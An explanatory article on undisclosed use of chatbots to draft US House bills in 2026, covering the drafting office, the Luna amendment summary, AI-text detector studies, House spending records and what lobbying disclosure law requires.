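# Undisclosed use of generative AI in drafting bills for the US House of Representatives, 2026

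## How a House bill is drafted and what was reported in August 2026

Members of the US House of Representatives introduce thousands of bills in each two-year Congress but write few of them alone. Aides, committee staff, federal agencies, lobbyists, campaigners and a nonpartisan office of House lawyers supply wording. On August 17, 2026, Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were using chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT to draft legislation. According to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, one staffer told Politico that people who use AI this way tend not to talk about it.

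Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot, that writes new text in response to an instruction. AI-drafted text here means bill or amendment language that such software first wrote, wholly or largely, even if someone edits it later. Disclosure means telling someone that generative AI was the source, but a staffer might tell the House's drafting lawyers and never tell other members or the public. A staffer might also use a chatbot only to summarize a bill or write a speech about it, without changing the bill's text. Drafting a bill, with or without a chatbot, is only an early step toward making it law.

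### From an idea to a draft

Anyone may write a bill, but only a member of the House, or a delegate from the District of Columbia or a territory, may introduce it in the House. The Congressional Research Service guide *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* (2023) lists executive agencies, the White House, states, citizens and interest groups among the possible sources of an idea for a bill, and any of them may also help draft it. Outsiders' share of the drafting was hard to see long before chatbots existed. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies operate, has said that exactly how agencies and Congress interact over drafting is obscure, despite the amount of help agencies give.

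The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2025) starts with the problem to solve and the policy meant to solve it, before any wording. It then turns to questions for the people behind the bill, such as whether a rule for "the States" also covers the District of Columbia and the territories, which agency will run the program, whether the penalty for breaking the rule is criminal or civil, when the rule takes effect, and whether it conflicts with existing law. These are policy choices, and the right wording depends on them.

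Many bills consist largely of edits to older law, and it is possible to imitate the look of these edits without knowing the rules behind them. Quotation marks enclose the new words, which become part of the older statute on enactment. The phrase "this Act" therefore refers to the older statute inside the quotation marks and to the new bill outside them. Drafters also have to know which document to amend. The United States Code arranges federal law by subject, but Congress has enacted only some of its titles as law in their own right. For those titles, a bill amends the Code. For the rest, it has to amend the original act, even though the Code reproduces the same provision, often under a different section number.

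### The Office of the Legislative Counsel

The House's drafting lawyers work in the Office of the Legislative Counsel (the drafting office). Congress set up a forerunner in the Revenue Act of 1918 and gave the House office its own charter in 1970, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014). Under the U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress*, the office exists to help the House achieve "a clear, faithful, and coherent expression of legislative policies", and its lawyers must stay impartial on those policies. They prepare drafts when a member asks and also advise on "drafts of legislation prepared by others", a duty that has been in the statute since 1970. The statute sets no conditions on who or what produced those drafts.

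The same law puts the House Office of the Legislative Counsel in an attorney-client relationship with every member and committee that consults it, and its lawyers treat all communications as confidential. If a staffer told the office that a chatbot wrote a text, neither the public nor other members would learn it from the office. The office serves members and committees and refers everyone else to their representative, so a lobbyist's or activist's text has to come in through a congressional office.

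The lawyers usually discuss a request with the member's staff, and several drafts may pass between them before a bill is ready. The lawyers specialize by subject and often work with the same committee for long stretches. When requests compete, the law gives priority to members negotiating a final text with the Senate, then to committees, then to members managing floor debate, and last to individual members with bills of their own. In the 118th Congress (2023–2024), the office prepared nearly three bills for every one that members introduced.

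No House rule requires members to use the office, although the Congressional Research Service describes its use as "nearly universal". *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, written testimony from the head of the office to a House budget hearing in April 2025, describes a new "formatting only" track, in which the office puts a client's existing text into bill format without any legal review. Burke presented the track as a way to save time, since "not all clients want full legal review", and did not connect it with AI. It is nonetheless the shortest official route from a chatbot's output to something that looks like a House bill. Burke gave no figure for how many clients choose it.

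### Introduction and amendment

A sponsor introduces a bill by dropping it into the hopper, a wooden box on the House floor, or by sending it electronically to the Clerk of the House. Only a paper bill needs the sponsor's original signature, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of House Bills* (2025). Either way, the sponsor must attach a statement of the constitutional power that would allow Congress to enact the bill.

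Readers of a bill see the names of its one sponsor and any cosponsors. For example, the entry for a 2025 resolution in support of Music in Our Schools Month in the Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings, names Representative Velázquez, seven cosponsors and the committee that received the measure, but no drafter. The nearest thing to a credit for an outside author is the phrase "by request", which a sponsor may add when introducing a bill on someone else's behalf. It signals that the sponsor may not fully support the text, but it does not identify who made the request or how that person wrote the bill.

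Once the House has numbered a bill and referred it to a committee, normally on the day of introduction, the sponsor cannot make even a small correction to it. The text can then change only through amendments in committee or on the floor, unless the sponsor starts again with a new bill. Amendments can add a lot of text. By Burke's figures, the defense authorization bill for 2025 left committee at 1,008 pages. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments to it, the House agreed to 338, and the version that passed was 1,484 pages long. The House does steer members toward its own lawyers at this stage. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2014 that guidelines from the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of floor debate, called for the drafting office's help with such amendments. Even so, a bill with no AI-drafted text when introduced could acquire some later. To become law, the bill must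 then pass the Senate in identical form and go to the president.

### What generative AI adds

Before chatbots, a person with no training could describe a policy but would have struggled to write something that resembled a statute. A chatbot can now turn a one-line instruction into numbered sections, definitions and an effective date within minutes, even if nobody has thought about the questions in the drafting office's guide. For example, if nobody has decided whether a program should reach the territories, the generated definition of "State" will still include or exclude them, and the person who asked for the bill may not notice that there was a choice.

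TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) compares this with how the House once wrote tax law. It draws partly on interviews by the legal scholars Shu-Yi Oei and Leigh Osofsky with government tax counsels. Ward Hussey, the principal House tax drafter for much of the postwar period, might begin with a "conceptual markup", a session on the substance of a proposal before any bill text existed. He then questioned the staff closely about consequences and alternatives before turning the policy into statutory language. The Ways and Means Committee, which handles tax bills, ended the purely conceptual markup in the mid-1990s by requiring bill text beforehand. Over time, outside groups sent in more proposals, and control over the wording spread to more people.

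So in at least one field, people were drafting bills before they had worked out the policy, decades before chatbots could do the drafting. TaxProf Blog describes generative AI as a possible endpoint of that decline, because a generated bill largely skips the conversation between the people who want a policy and the people who know how to write it. The post also says AI could help restore some of the lost expertise if staff used it repeatedly within such a conversation, instead of as the only step between idea and text. The history is persuasive for tax, where a small group of specialists once held unusual control, but it may fit other subjects less well.

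Staff may also learn less when they draft with AI. Burke's testimony describes joint drafting sessions as the main way the office teaches congressional aides to understand and explain legislation. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, another summary of the Politico report, relays the concern that staffers who draft with AI do not have to "learn the issue as deeply". Such an aide is less able to answer a lawyer's questions about what the bill is for.

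Some House members have been open about using AI for this purpose. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of House conservatives, presented a budget plan prepared with the help of a tool nicknamed the "Byrd Bot". Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reported that the group had developed it to search documents and generate legislation that complies with the Senate's Byrd Rule, which requires provisions in certain fast-tracked budget bills to have a budgetary effect. The committee publicly disclosed its use of a tool built for one task, while Politico reported on the quieter, everyday use of general chatbots.

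### The Politico report

Owen Dahlkamp wrote the Politico story. According to The Next Web's summary, he interviewed eight current and former officials who had worked with the drafting office. Four congressional staffers involved in drafting said that AI use was becoming routine in the House. The summary doesn't make clear whether those four are among the eight. The story's most quoted claim is that the office's lawyers spend longer repairing AI-drafted legislation than they would writing it from scratch. The Next Web attributes that claim to a person who has advised the office on the technology, but Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* attributes it to one of the congressional staffers.

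Some bill text comes from outside Congress. Gizmodo quotes a staffer as saying that outside people and organizations are "going to Claude or ChatGPT to draft the legislative language itself". An advocacy group may not tell an aide that it used AI to write a draft, so the aide could forward the draft to the drafting office without hiding anything.

The published evidence on non-disclosure is thin. It consists mainly of one anonymous staffer's remark that AI users generally keep quiet about the practice, which still feels taboo. The remark is believable because the staffer works among the people it describes, but it is only one person's impression. It also doesn't specify whom users keep this from, and staff who keep quiet in front of colleagues might still be frank with the drafting lawyers. The people who complained to Politico about AI-drafted bills evidently believed they could tell which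 bills those were, either because someone had told them or from the wording.

Politico granted several of its sources anonymity because they were not authorized to speak on the record. This is common in reporting on Congress, but it means outsiders cannot judge how much of the drafting each source sees. Others spoke under their own names, including Wade Ballou, who led the drafting office from 2016 to 2024. The accounts in The Next Web, Engadget and Gizmodo include neither a count of AI-drafted bills nor an estimate of their share. The one large number in the story, a 72 percent rise in requests to the office early in the current Congress, covers all kinds of requests.

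The Next Web mentions only one public incident. In June 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, drew criticism over a Claude-generated summary of an amendment. Luna said that AI had not written the amendment itself. Gizmodo found the episode more ambiguous, because an earlier post, which Luna deleted and replaced, seemed to confirm that the chatbot had at least edited legislative text.

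Politico also reported that no bill on which either chamber had voted had turned out to be entirely AI-written. The evidence is limited to drafts arriving at the drafting office and does not cover laws passed by Congress. However, almost every House bill passes through that office, and a bill that began in ChatGPT would not count as entirely AI-written once a lawyer had revised it, even if whole sections kept their original wording. The official record would not reveal the bill's origin, because it does not show who drafted a bill or with what tools.

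## How much congressional text is written with AI, and how anyone can tell

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share of House bills that were first drafted with a chatbot. Because the official record does not show who drafted a bill, reporters and researchers have relied on indirect evidence: one aide's pasting error, interviews, AI detectors and the House's spending records. There is good evidence that congressional offices use generative AI for speeches, tributes and summaries, but much less evidence about bill text.

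### The Luna amendment

In June 2026, House members were filing amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. A member who files an amendment with the Rules Committee also supplies a short summary, which the committee posts on its website. On June 24, Washington Post reporter John Hudson shared a screenshot of a summary from Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office that contained the words "11:25 AM????Claude responded:", according to The Advocate (2026). One of Luna's aides had copied an answer from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, along with the time stamp and label.

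The words just before the time stamp made no sense as a description of the amendment. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) quotes a fragment about "increasing example specific factors", followed by "Identical to H.R. 100 (118th Congress)." These words may be the end of the aide's instructions to Claude, which may have included a sample to imitate, since members sometimes note in a summary that their amendment is identical to an existing bill. An ordinary summary followed the label. The Verge's *Congresswoman denies staff used AI to write defense funding amendment* quotes its opening, about requiring the Secretary of Defense to designate military activities at the southwest land border as a "named operation".

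The House Rules Committee noted in its list of amendments to the previous year's defense bill that the summaries were "derived from information provided by sponsors", which helps explain how an aide's pasted text could reach an official website. The stray words soon disappeared from the site, but Claude's wording seems to have survived. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a guide to the amendments for Republican members, contains a summary without them whose opening matches The Verge's quotation word for word. The summary omits a clause stating that the amendment does not authorize military force. The House adopted the amendment by voice vote in a block with dozens of others, so some members may have read only the summaries.

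Luna responded the same day. In a post quoted in The New Republic's *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill*, she said staff had used AI to check the spelling and grammar of the summary, not "the actual amendment text itself". She called this "not a shocker", saying most staff use AI. In another post, she wrote that "NO Legislation is ever drafted with AI", because all House bill text comes from the drafting office, which she said was prohibited from using AI. The pasted words were in the summary, not the amendment, contrary to The New Republic's headline.

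Daniel Cooper (2026), in *C'mon, you don't need an AI to check your spelling*, reported the claim that Claude was used only for proofreading. This claim is hard to reconcile with the pasted text, in which a complete summary follows the label, and with one of Luna's own posts, which called it "an AI summary of the bill". Luna later told the Post that there was "nothing illegal about him [the aide] doing a summary". The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and errors involving AI, also describes Claude as preparing the summary (*Incident 1641*, 2026).

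The amendment file gives some support to Luna's statement that AI had not written the amendment itself. The text in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) carries a time stamp of 3:57 p.m. on June 22 and a file path containing "VHLC", which probably refers to the House Legislative Counsel, the drafting office. The file's name on the committee's website appears to record an upload at 11:26 a.m. on June 23, one minute after the time in the pasted Claude label. If so, the aide probably asked Claude to summarize a finished amendment while submitting it.

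That still leaves open who wrote the first draft. Luna's staff could have sent the drafting office text written by a chatbot, perhaps on the formatting-only track. The deleted post that Gizmodo described is another reason for doubt. But no public evidence shows that Claude drafted the amendment.

Luna's broader claim that nobody drafts legislation with AI is wrong. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write...* (2026) notes that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that he had used ChatGPT to draft parts of a federal bill. Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona state representative, used ChatGPT in 2024 for part of a bill on political deepfakes that became state law. The public knows about both cases because the sponsors talked about them.

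A pasting error can prove that one office used a chatbot for one document, but counting such errors would be a poor way to measure AI use, because an aide who copies only the chatbot's answer leaves no label. Errors are also more likely to survive in a summary, which an aide can paste into a form, than in bill text that has gone through the drafting office. The lack of such an error in a bill is therefore weak evidence that chatbots did not help write it.

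### What staff told reporters

The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers for its August investigation. Its examples include one person who writes federal legislative text with AI, a Republican aide who uses Copilot for appropriations amendments. These amendments change bills that fund the government, and some just raise one dollar figure and lower another. The aide could therefore be using Copilot for anything from filling in a template to composing new limits on how an agency spends its money.

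Other examples involve tasks other than drafting. The same aide's subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write lawmakers' questions. While working on a housing bill that passed in 2026, Representative Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying single-family homes. The answers may have influenced his view of the policy, but the article does not suggest that the chatbot supplied any of the bill's wording.

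Much of the rest is ordinary office work. Sydney Broome, press secretary to Representative Cleo Fields of Louisiana, used Claude to find reporters in an unfamiliar city and said AI saved three or four hours a week. Broome does not use it to write anything in Fields's name. Another aide loaded years of contacts and text messages into a personal Claude account to build a database of dealings with reporters. A third was exploring how to train AI on a lawmaker's past statements to write in the lawmaker's voice. An office could do all of this without producing any AI-drafted text.

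Politico's sources were closer to the drafting, while the Post spoke to people in a wider range of jobs. The two investigations make it likely that the practice extends well beyond a few offices. But neither outlet interviewed a random sample, and a staffer who says that "most" colleagues use AI may be counting people who use it only for email.

People inside an office may not know how much AI their colleagues use. One Republican press secretary told the Post that an assistant had used AI in violation of the office's policy. The Post also found that staff poorly understood the House's rules and that the House seldom enforced them, so some interviewees may have had reason to understate their own AI use. Others may have exaggerated how common AI use was, especially if, like Luna, they were defending their own office.

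### Detectors and the Congressional Record

Amber Hulse, a South Dakota state senator who uses AI to write speeches and legislation, told the Post that listeners start to notice speeches "very clearly written by AI". However, *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) reviews several controlled tests in which people identified AI text with 50 to 55 percent accuracy, when guessing would give about 50 percent. In another test, participants correctly identified 67 percent of the human-written texts but only 32 percent of the AI-written ones. House drafting lawyers may do better with bills because they know the genre and can spot a citation to a section that does not exist, although an aide could make the same mistake without AI.

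AI detectors look for patterns that human readers miss. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a pilot study of AI use in government documents, describes several designs. Some detectors measure how predictable a passage is to a language model, since chatbots tend to produce likely sequences of words. Others, including the commercial detector Pangram, learn from paired examples of human and AI writing. A third kind looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice, and works only if the chatbot's developer has built in a matching one.

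*Who Uses AI in Congress?* (2026), a newsletter post by Nicholas Decker, who calls it a first pass at a paper, is the broadest attempt to measure AI writing in Congress. Decker ran the AI detector Pangram on the entire Congressional Record and the full text of every bill from the 118th and 119th Congresses, starting in January 2023. In the latest three months of the data, Pangram classed 25 percent of documents submitted to the Record as AI-generated.

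Most of the AI-written text in the Congressional Record is not debate. Pangram found that AI had largely written about 3 percent of floor speeches, compared with 26 percent of "extensions of remarks", the part of the Record where members submit congratulations, tributes and commentary. Counting partial AI help almost doubled the apparent use of AI in speeches, while most of the ceremonial texts were written entirely by humans or entirely by AI. An aide can generate such texts from a few facts about a retiring teacher or a winning football team, with little legal risk if the phrasing is bland.

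Pangram processed all of the bills, but Decker's written account gives no AI share for them. It reports that AI use had no detectable effect on what bills proposed or how many bills members produced. To compare content, Decker had Claude rate texts on five political dimensions. AI-written text was more socially progressive than other text from the same party, by about 30 percent of the gap between the parties. The difference was smaller in bills, where it seemed to come from resolutions rather than substantive legislation. Many resolutions honor a group or express an opinion, often in paragraphs that resemble the tributes in the Record, so a detector that works on speeches may work fairly well on them too.

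Decker concludes that there is so far no reason to worry that AI is influencing legislation, which goes further than the evidence. If Pangram missed many AI-drafted bills, they would be counted as human-written, shrinking any difference between the two groups. The detector's errors could therefore explain a failure to find a difference. A member of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that follows technology in legislatures, commented under the post that bill counts also don't capture effects on the quality of legislation and on oversight.

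Decker withdrew one finding after publication. The post originally reported, based on quarterly congressional employment records, that staffers carried their AI habits from office to office. Decker then found that the statistical model had not accounted for the general rise in AI use over time. That rise alone would make staffers who moved seem to bring more AI use to their new offices. After fixing the error, Decker found no evidence that staffers took the habit with them. The post's introduction still contains the original claim.

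A second count, Jonathan Gillham's *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record* (2026), gives much higher figures for speeches. Gillham ran a detector on 21,388 floor remarks of more than 100 words. It classified 8.4 percent of remarks from 2025 as likely AI, and 12.2 percent of those from 2026 through August 17. In the House, the rate rose from 11.4 to 14.8 percent. Gillham runs Originality.ai, which sells the detector and so benefits from interest in AI-written text.

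Gillham counted any remark that the detector rated as AI-written with a confidence of at least 0.50, while Decker's 3 percent covers speeches that AI largely wrote. The two also used different detectors and periods. Some gap is therefore unsurprising, but a fourfold gap shows how much the estimate depends on the detector and the threshold. The year-to-year increase Gillham found is probably more informative than the share in either year, because a constant rate of false alarms would affect both years. Gillham also looked for leftover chatbot text like Luna's and found none, and no speaker disclosed that AI had drafted the remarks. Requests to the drafting office are confidential, so the study could not cover them.

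Neither account reports how often its detector flags congressional text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when almost nobody in Congress could have used a chatbot. Decker's data start too late for this check. An earlier version of Gillham's study went back to 2020, but the September 2026 revision covers only 2025 and 2026. Decker cites outside research for Pangram's accuracy and thanks one of the company's founders for free use of the software. One reader of the post doubted that any detector could have no false positives.

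Suvanto and colleagues studied undisclosed AI use in the British and Swedish parliaments. They had AI summarize human-written texts from before modern chatbots and then write new full texts from the summaries, to imitate an aide who starts with a few key points. They trained a detector on 1,400 human texts and 1,400 AI texts in each language, then ran it on newer material, using texts from 2021 and most of 2022 to measure false alarms. They found that undisclosed AI use rose steadily in both parliaments from 2022 onward.

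This is stronger evidence of a trend than either American count, although it comes from British written statements and Swedish motions, in which members make suggestions to parliament. Both are mostly ordinary prose. The same design would suit House bills, since decades of bills predate ChatGPT. The training set would have to include AI text like what aides send to the drafting office, as well as versions revised by lawyers.

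### Why bills are harder to test

Luna's amendment shows why detection is difficult. It sets a deadline "180 days after the date of the enactment of this Act", calls for an unclassified summary that "may include a classified annex", and ends with definitions. Drafters have used such phrases for years, and a chatbot trained on federal legislation will use them too because they are correct. A detector that treats predictable wording as a sign of AI could therefore flag a careful human drafter's work, and one trained to ignore legal formulas may have little text left to examine.

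The signs of AI writing found in speeches are mostly missing from bills. Decker found that AI-written speeches were wordier, tended to use "we" rather than "I" and referred less to specific things. Bills don't use "I" or "we", and they have to refer to specific agencies, programs and sections of law. Suvanto and colleagues note that general-purpose detectors can perform poorly, while those built for one subject can be nearly perfect. Pangram's record on essays or news articles is therefore a weak guide to how well it would work on an amendment to the tax code.

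Detectors also make more mistakes on short passages, and much of a bill may consist of small edits to older law. If an aide asks ChatGPT for an amendment that replaces "2027" with "2029" in an existing program, the wording would be the same whoever wrote it. A single AI-written section in a thousand-page bill would barely affect a score for the whole document, so a researcher would have to test the bill section by section and accept more errors on the shorter passages.

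If the drafting lawyers rewrite a chatbot's draft, the introduced bill may contain few of the original words. A detector might then correctly classify the final wording as human, but choices the chatbot made could remain, such as a definition that leaves out the territories. Text from the formatting-only track should keep more of its original wording, so a scan of introduced bills would tend to catch the drafts that lawyers had changed least.

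### What a flagged bill would mean

Even a good detector can produce misleading results when few bills are AI-drafted. Suppose members introduce 10,000 bills in a Congress, and a detector catches 90 percent of the AI-drafted ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The bill count is close to the 10,564 of the 118th Congress, a figure The Next Web cites from testimony by the head of the drafting office. The detection rates are hypothetical, and real detectors would probably do worse on statutory text.

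| | If 5% of bills are AI-drafted | If 1% of bills are AI-drafted |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted bills | 500 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 450 | 90 |
| Missed | 50 | 10 |
| Wrongly flagged | 95 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 17% | 52% |

If 5 percent of bills are drafted with AI, most flags are correct, but 95 sponsors could face a false accusation. If the share is 1 percent, the same detector produces more false flags than true ones, because even a small error rate yields many mistakes across so many human-drafted bills. A flag might justify asking the sponsor's office how it wrote the bill, but it would not be enough to justify a news story naming the sponsor or a penalty.

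Estimating the overall share is easier than judging one bill, because a researcher can correct for known error rates. The researcher subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then divides the result by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. In the 5 percent case, the detector flags 545 bills, or 5.45 percent. Subtracting 1 gives 4.45, and dividing by 0.89 gives 5 percent. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* describes a related method from 2024 that estimates the AI-modified share of a collection of documents. Researchers used it to estimate that 6.5 to 16.9 percent of the text in peer reviews written for AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release was likely AI-modified.

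The correction works only if the error rates are right. Suppose a scan flags 189 of 10,000 bills, as in the 1 percent case, but nobody has measured the false-alarm rate on bills. If that rate is 0.1 percent, about 2 percent of the bills are AI-drafted. If it is 1.5 percent, the share is about 0.4 percent. A difference of 1.4 percentage points in the false-alarm rate therefore changes the estimate more than fourfold. Running the detector on bills from before 2022 would take little effort and remove much of this uncertainty. The detection rate is harder to measure because it requires real bills known to have begun with AI, and staff rarely identify them.

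### What spending records show

House spending records offer evidence of AI use that doesn't depend on judging prose. POPVOX's *Early signs of AI tool adoption in House of Representatives spending* searched the House's public accounts for payments to AI companies and found 1,140 entries totaling $156,693 from January 2025 through March 2026. ChatGPT accounted for about 72 percent, and Claude for $13,396. Spending in the first quarter of 2026 was 3.5 times that of a year earlier. Members' own offices paid about two-thirds of the total and committees about a fifth.

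The total also includes about $29,000 for Otter.ai, which mainly transcribes speech, and Descript, which edits audio and video. Neither is an obvious tool for writing a bill. Even a ChatGPT subscription shows only that an office had access. The accounts do not record whether aides used it, or whether they used it for an amendment or a press release. Some offices pay for a full year in advance early in the year, so a first-quarter payment may cover many months of use.

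POPVOX's total leaves out the largest known rollout. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licenses in 2025, and the Post reported that roughly half were in use, but no entry in the accounts names Copilot. In the same period, the Chief Administrative Officer, who runs the House's technology services, paid Microsoft about $2.2 million under general descriptions that do not separate AI from other software. Offices can also get Google's Gemini through a broader Google package. POPVOX found no spending it could reliably attribute to Gemini, and its only match for the name was a food and drink purchase. Its Senate data, which come from less detailed PDF reports, contained no matches for the main AI tools.

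Free and personal accounts do not appear in these records either, unless the House reimburses the user. The records would not show the aide who put years of contacts into a personal Claude account, or a colleague who pasted a bill into the free version of ChatGPT. They also exclude the lobbyists and advocacy groups that send drafts to congressional offices, because those groups pay for their own software.

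## Lobbyists' and advocacy groups' drafts, and what the law makes them disclose

A lobbyist or activist who wants Congress to change a law can send a member's aide a memo about the problem or a finished draft of a bill. A finished draft saves the aide work and gives the outside group more say over the wording. The aide may edit it, forward it to the drafting office, or file it as an amendment with few changes. The aide usually knows which group sent the draft, but the bill will not name the group.

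### Outside drafting before chatbots

In May 2013 The New York Times reported that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill. The bill loosened a restriction on banks' trading in derivatives, financial contracts whose value depends on some other asset. Citigroup and other banks had prepared two crucial paragraphs, which lawmakers copied almost word for word, making two words plural. The public learned how closely the bill followed the bank's text because reporters obtained emails that showed it.

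Copying is also common in state legislatures. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a computer comparison of state bills with model bills, which companies and advocacy groups write for lawmakers to adopt. They found that over eight years legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from these models, and more than 2,100 had become law. The rate in the House may be quite different, since House members have paid staff and a drafting office, while many state legislators have little help.

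The comparison worked because the copies shared wording with the originals. A chatbot can reword a model bill for each legislator who receives it without changing the policy, and a search for matching text would miss many of those versions. Generative AI could therefore make outside authorship harder to trace even if outside groups write no more bills than before.

### What lobbyists have to report

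The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 is mainly about who pays for lobbying. Its stated purpose, in the United States Code's *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (2021), is "public awareness of the efforts of paid lobbyists". The Act defines a lobbying contact as a communication to a covered official, such as a member of Congress or an aide, on a client's behalf about matters that include federal legislation and "legislative proposals". A paid lobbyist who emails an aide a draft bill is therefore normally making a lobbying contact. Writing the draft, with or without a chatbot, also counts as lobbying activity if the lobbyist intends to use it in such a contact.

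Under the Act, a lobbyist is someone who makes more than one contact for a paying client and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. The lobbyist's employer must register within 45 days unless its lobbying income or expenses are below set limits. The Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* (2026) puts the current limits at $3,500 a quarter in income from one client for a lobbying firm, and $16,000 a quarter in expenses for an organization with its own lobbyists. The registration lists the client, the lobbyists, any senior government or congressional jobs they held in the past 20 years, and the issues they expect to work on. It also lists certain outside funders and foreign interests.

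Each quarter, the registrant files a report for every client. The report must cover:

- the specific issues, with bill numbers where practicable
- the chambers of Congress and federal agencies that the lobbyists contacted
- the names of the lobbyists who worked on each issue area
- an estimate of the client's payments, for a lobbying firm, or of total lobbying expenses, for an organization lobbying on its own behalf

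Filers round amounts above $5,000 to the nearest $10,000. They name the House or the Senate, but not the member or aide who received a draft. They also don't have to state whether the client supported or opposed a bill.

A lobbying disclosure needs more than a bill number. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) points out that a client may care about only one provision of a long bill. Its model entry for a client interested in military cleanup funding gives the bill number, the relevant title and "all provisions relating to environmental restoration". A reader could use such an entry to link a client to a provision, but not to tell whether the lobbyist wrote the provision, asked for a small change or tried to block it.

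Neither the statute nor the guidance on registrations and quarterly reports requires a filer to state who drafted any text or whether AI was involved. The Clerk's notices from 2019 through July 2026 cover deadlines, thresholds and revisions to the guidance, and none mentions AI. A lobbyist who sends an aide a bill written by ChatGPT without saying so has not broken the Act's reporting rules. Congress would have to change the statute to require this disclosure, because the Clerk's guidance does not have the force of law.

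A lobbying report can include spending on AI without showing it separately. An organization with its own lobbyists has to count all of its lobbying expenses, and the guidance gives the example of a research assistant who prepares talking points for a chief executive's meeting with an official. By the same reasoning, the organization should count the cost of a chatbot that its staff use to draft bills. But it reports only one rounded total, so readers could not identify a few hundred dollars spent on software. A lobbying firm reports what the client pays, so the firm's own subscription would not be included unless it billed the client for it.

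AI could even reduce what the public learns, because whether someone counts as a lobbyist depends partly on the share of their time spent lobbying. Suppose a trade group's employee works 500 hours in a quarter and spends 110 of them on lobbying, including 30 hours writing a bill. That is 22 percent, enough to qualify as a lobbyist. If a chatbot cuts the writing to 5 hours and the employee spends the other 25 on work unrelated to lobbying, the share falls to 17 percent, which is too low to qualify. A group with no other lobbyist would then not have to register, even though it sent the same bill to the same offices. A group that has already registered, however, must keep reporting until it ends its registration.

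The Lobbying Disclosure Act does not require lobbyists to tell House aides whether a chatbot wrote a draft, even if an aide asks. In a conversation, a lobbyist must identify the client and say whether the lobbyist is registered, but only if the aide asks. In an email, a registered lobbyist must volunteer information only about foreign clients and other foreign interests.

Some drafts fall outside these rules. An unpaid activist who sends bills to Congress is not a lobbyist under the Act, and publishing a model bill on a website is not a lobbying contact. The Act also exempts written information that an official has specifically requested, and a lobbyist might rely on this exemption after an aide asks for draft language. It is debatable whether a whole bill counts as "information". Even if it does, the guidance treats exempt communications as lobbying activity when they support contacts that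 are not exempt.

### How lobbyists and advocates use AI

Surveys suggest that AI is now common in lobbying, but none described here gives a figure for drafting bill text. Quorum, which sells software to public affairs teams, surveyed 225 professionals for *Resource constraints, impending election pressures compound advocacy complexity* (2024) and found that 64 percent were not using AI. In Quorum's *Benchmarking Your Team* (2025), 53.8 percent of just over 200 respondents reported using it. Their uses included analyzing legislation, summarizing hearings and drafting communications. About 27 percent described themselves as "cautious and unsure".

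*The 2026 State of Government Affairs Report* (2026), a FiscalNote survey of 181 people, found that 54 percent used AI to analyze or summarize bills, up from 30 percent the year before, and 57 percent used it for brainstorming, up from 29 percent. Some of the apparent rise could be because FiscalNote seems to have reached a different mix of people. The earlier survey, *State of Government Affairs 2025* (2025), had nearly 1,000 respondents, and the share working mainly on state government rose from 24 percent in that survey to 63 percent in the 2026 one.

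Political consultants report heavier use of AI. In the American Association of Political Consultants' *2026 Member Survey* (2026), 57 percent of respondents said they used AI for work at least once a day, up from 34 percent in 2025. But only 35 percent worked on issue advocacy, and many specialize in advertising, fundraising or polling, so the survey is weak evidence about the use of AI to draft bills.

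The choice of survey questions also hides the use of AI in drafting. The Public Affairs Council's *Delivering & measuring value with AI* (2026) shows a 2024 survey of US members that listed summarizing or analyzing bills as a use of AI, but not writing them. A lobbyist who used ChatGPT to write an amendment would probably have chosen "content generation", the same answer as colleagues who used it for newsletters.

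Direct evidence of outside groups drafting with AI is mostly anecdotal. In 2023, a lobbyist told Bloomberg Government that their firm was using AI for policy research and early drafts, but did not specify whether the drafts included bills (*Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises*). Politico's more specific reporting includes the staffer's account of outside groups using Claude and ChatGPT to write legislative language. According to The Next Web, Politico also quoted Charlotte Lee, who helped design software that the drafting office uses, as saying that "members and interest groups get to write things with AI". Some groups therefore probably send AI-drafted text, but these accounts do not show how many.

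### Products and agents

Groups can draft a bill with an ordinary chatbot, and many public affairs professionals start with ChatGPT, according to an official quoted in the Public Affairs Council's *How AI Is Reshaping Advocacy and Public Affairs Strategy*. Companies also sell specialized tools, such as FiscalNote's PolicyNote, though they market them mostly for tracking legislation. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that PolicyNote helps draft legislation as well as track it. FiscalNote's description of the product in its 2026 survey report lists tracking, analysis and an assistant that answers questions about bills, but not drafting. The company claims clients in all three branches of the federal government, but did not tell McQue or the public which government bodies use PolicyNote.

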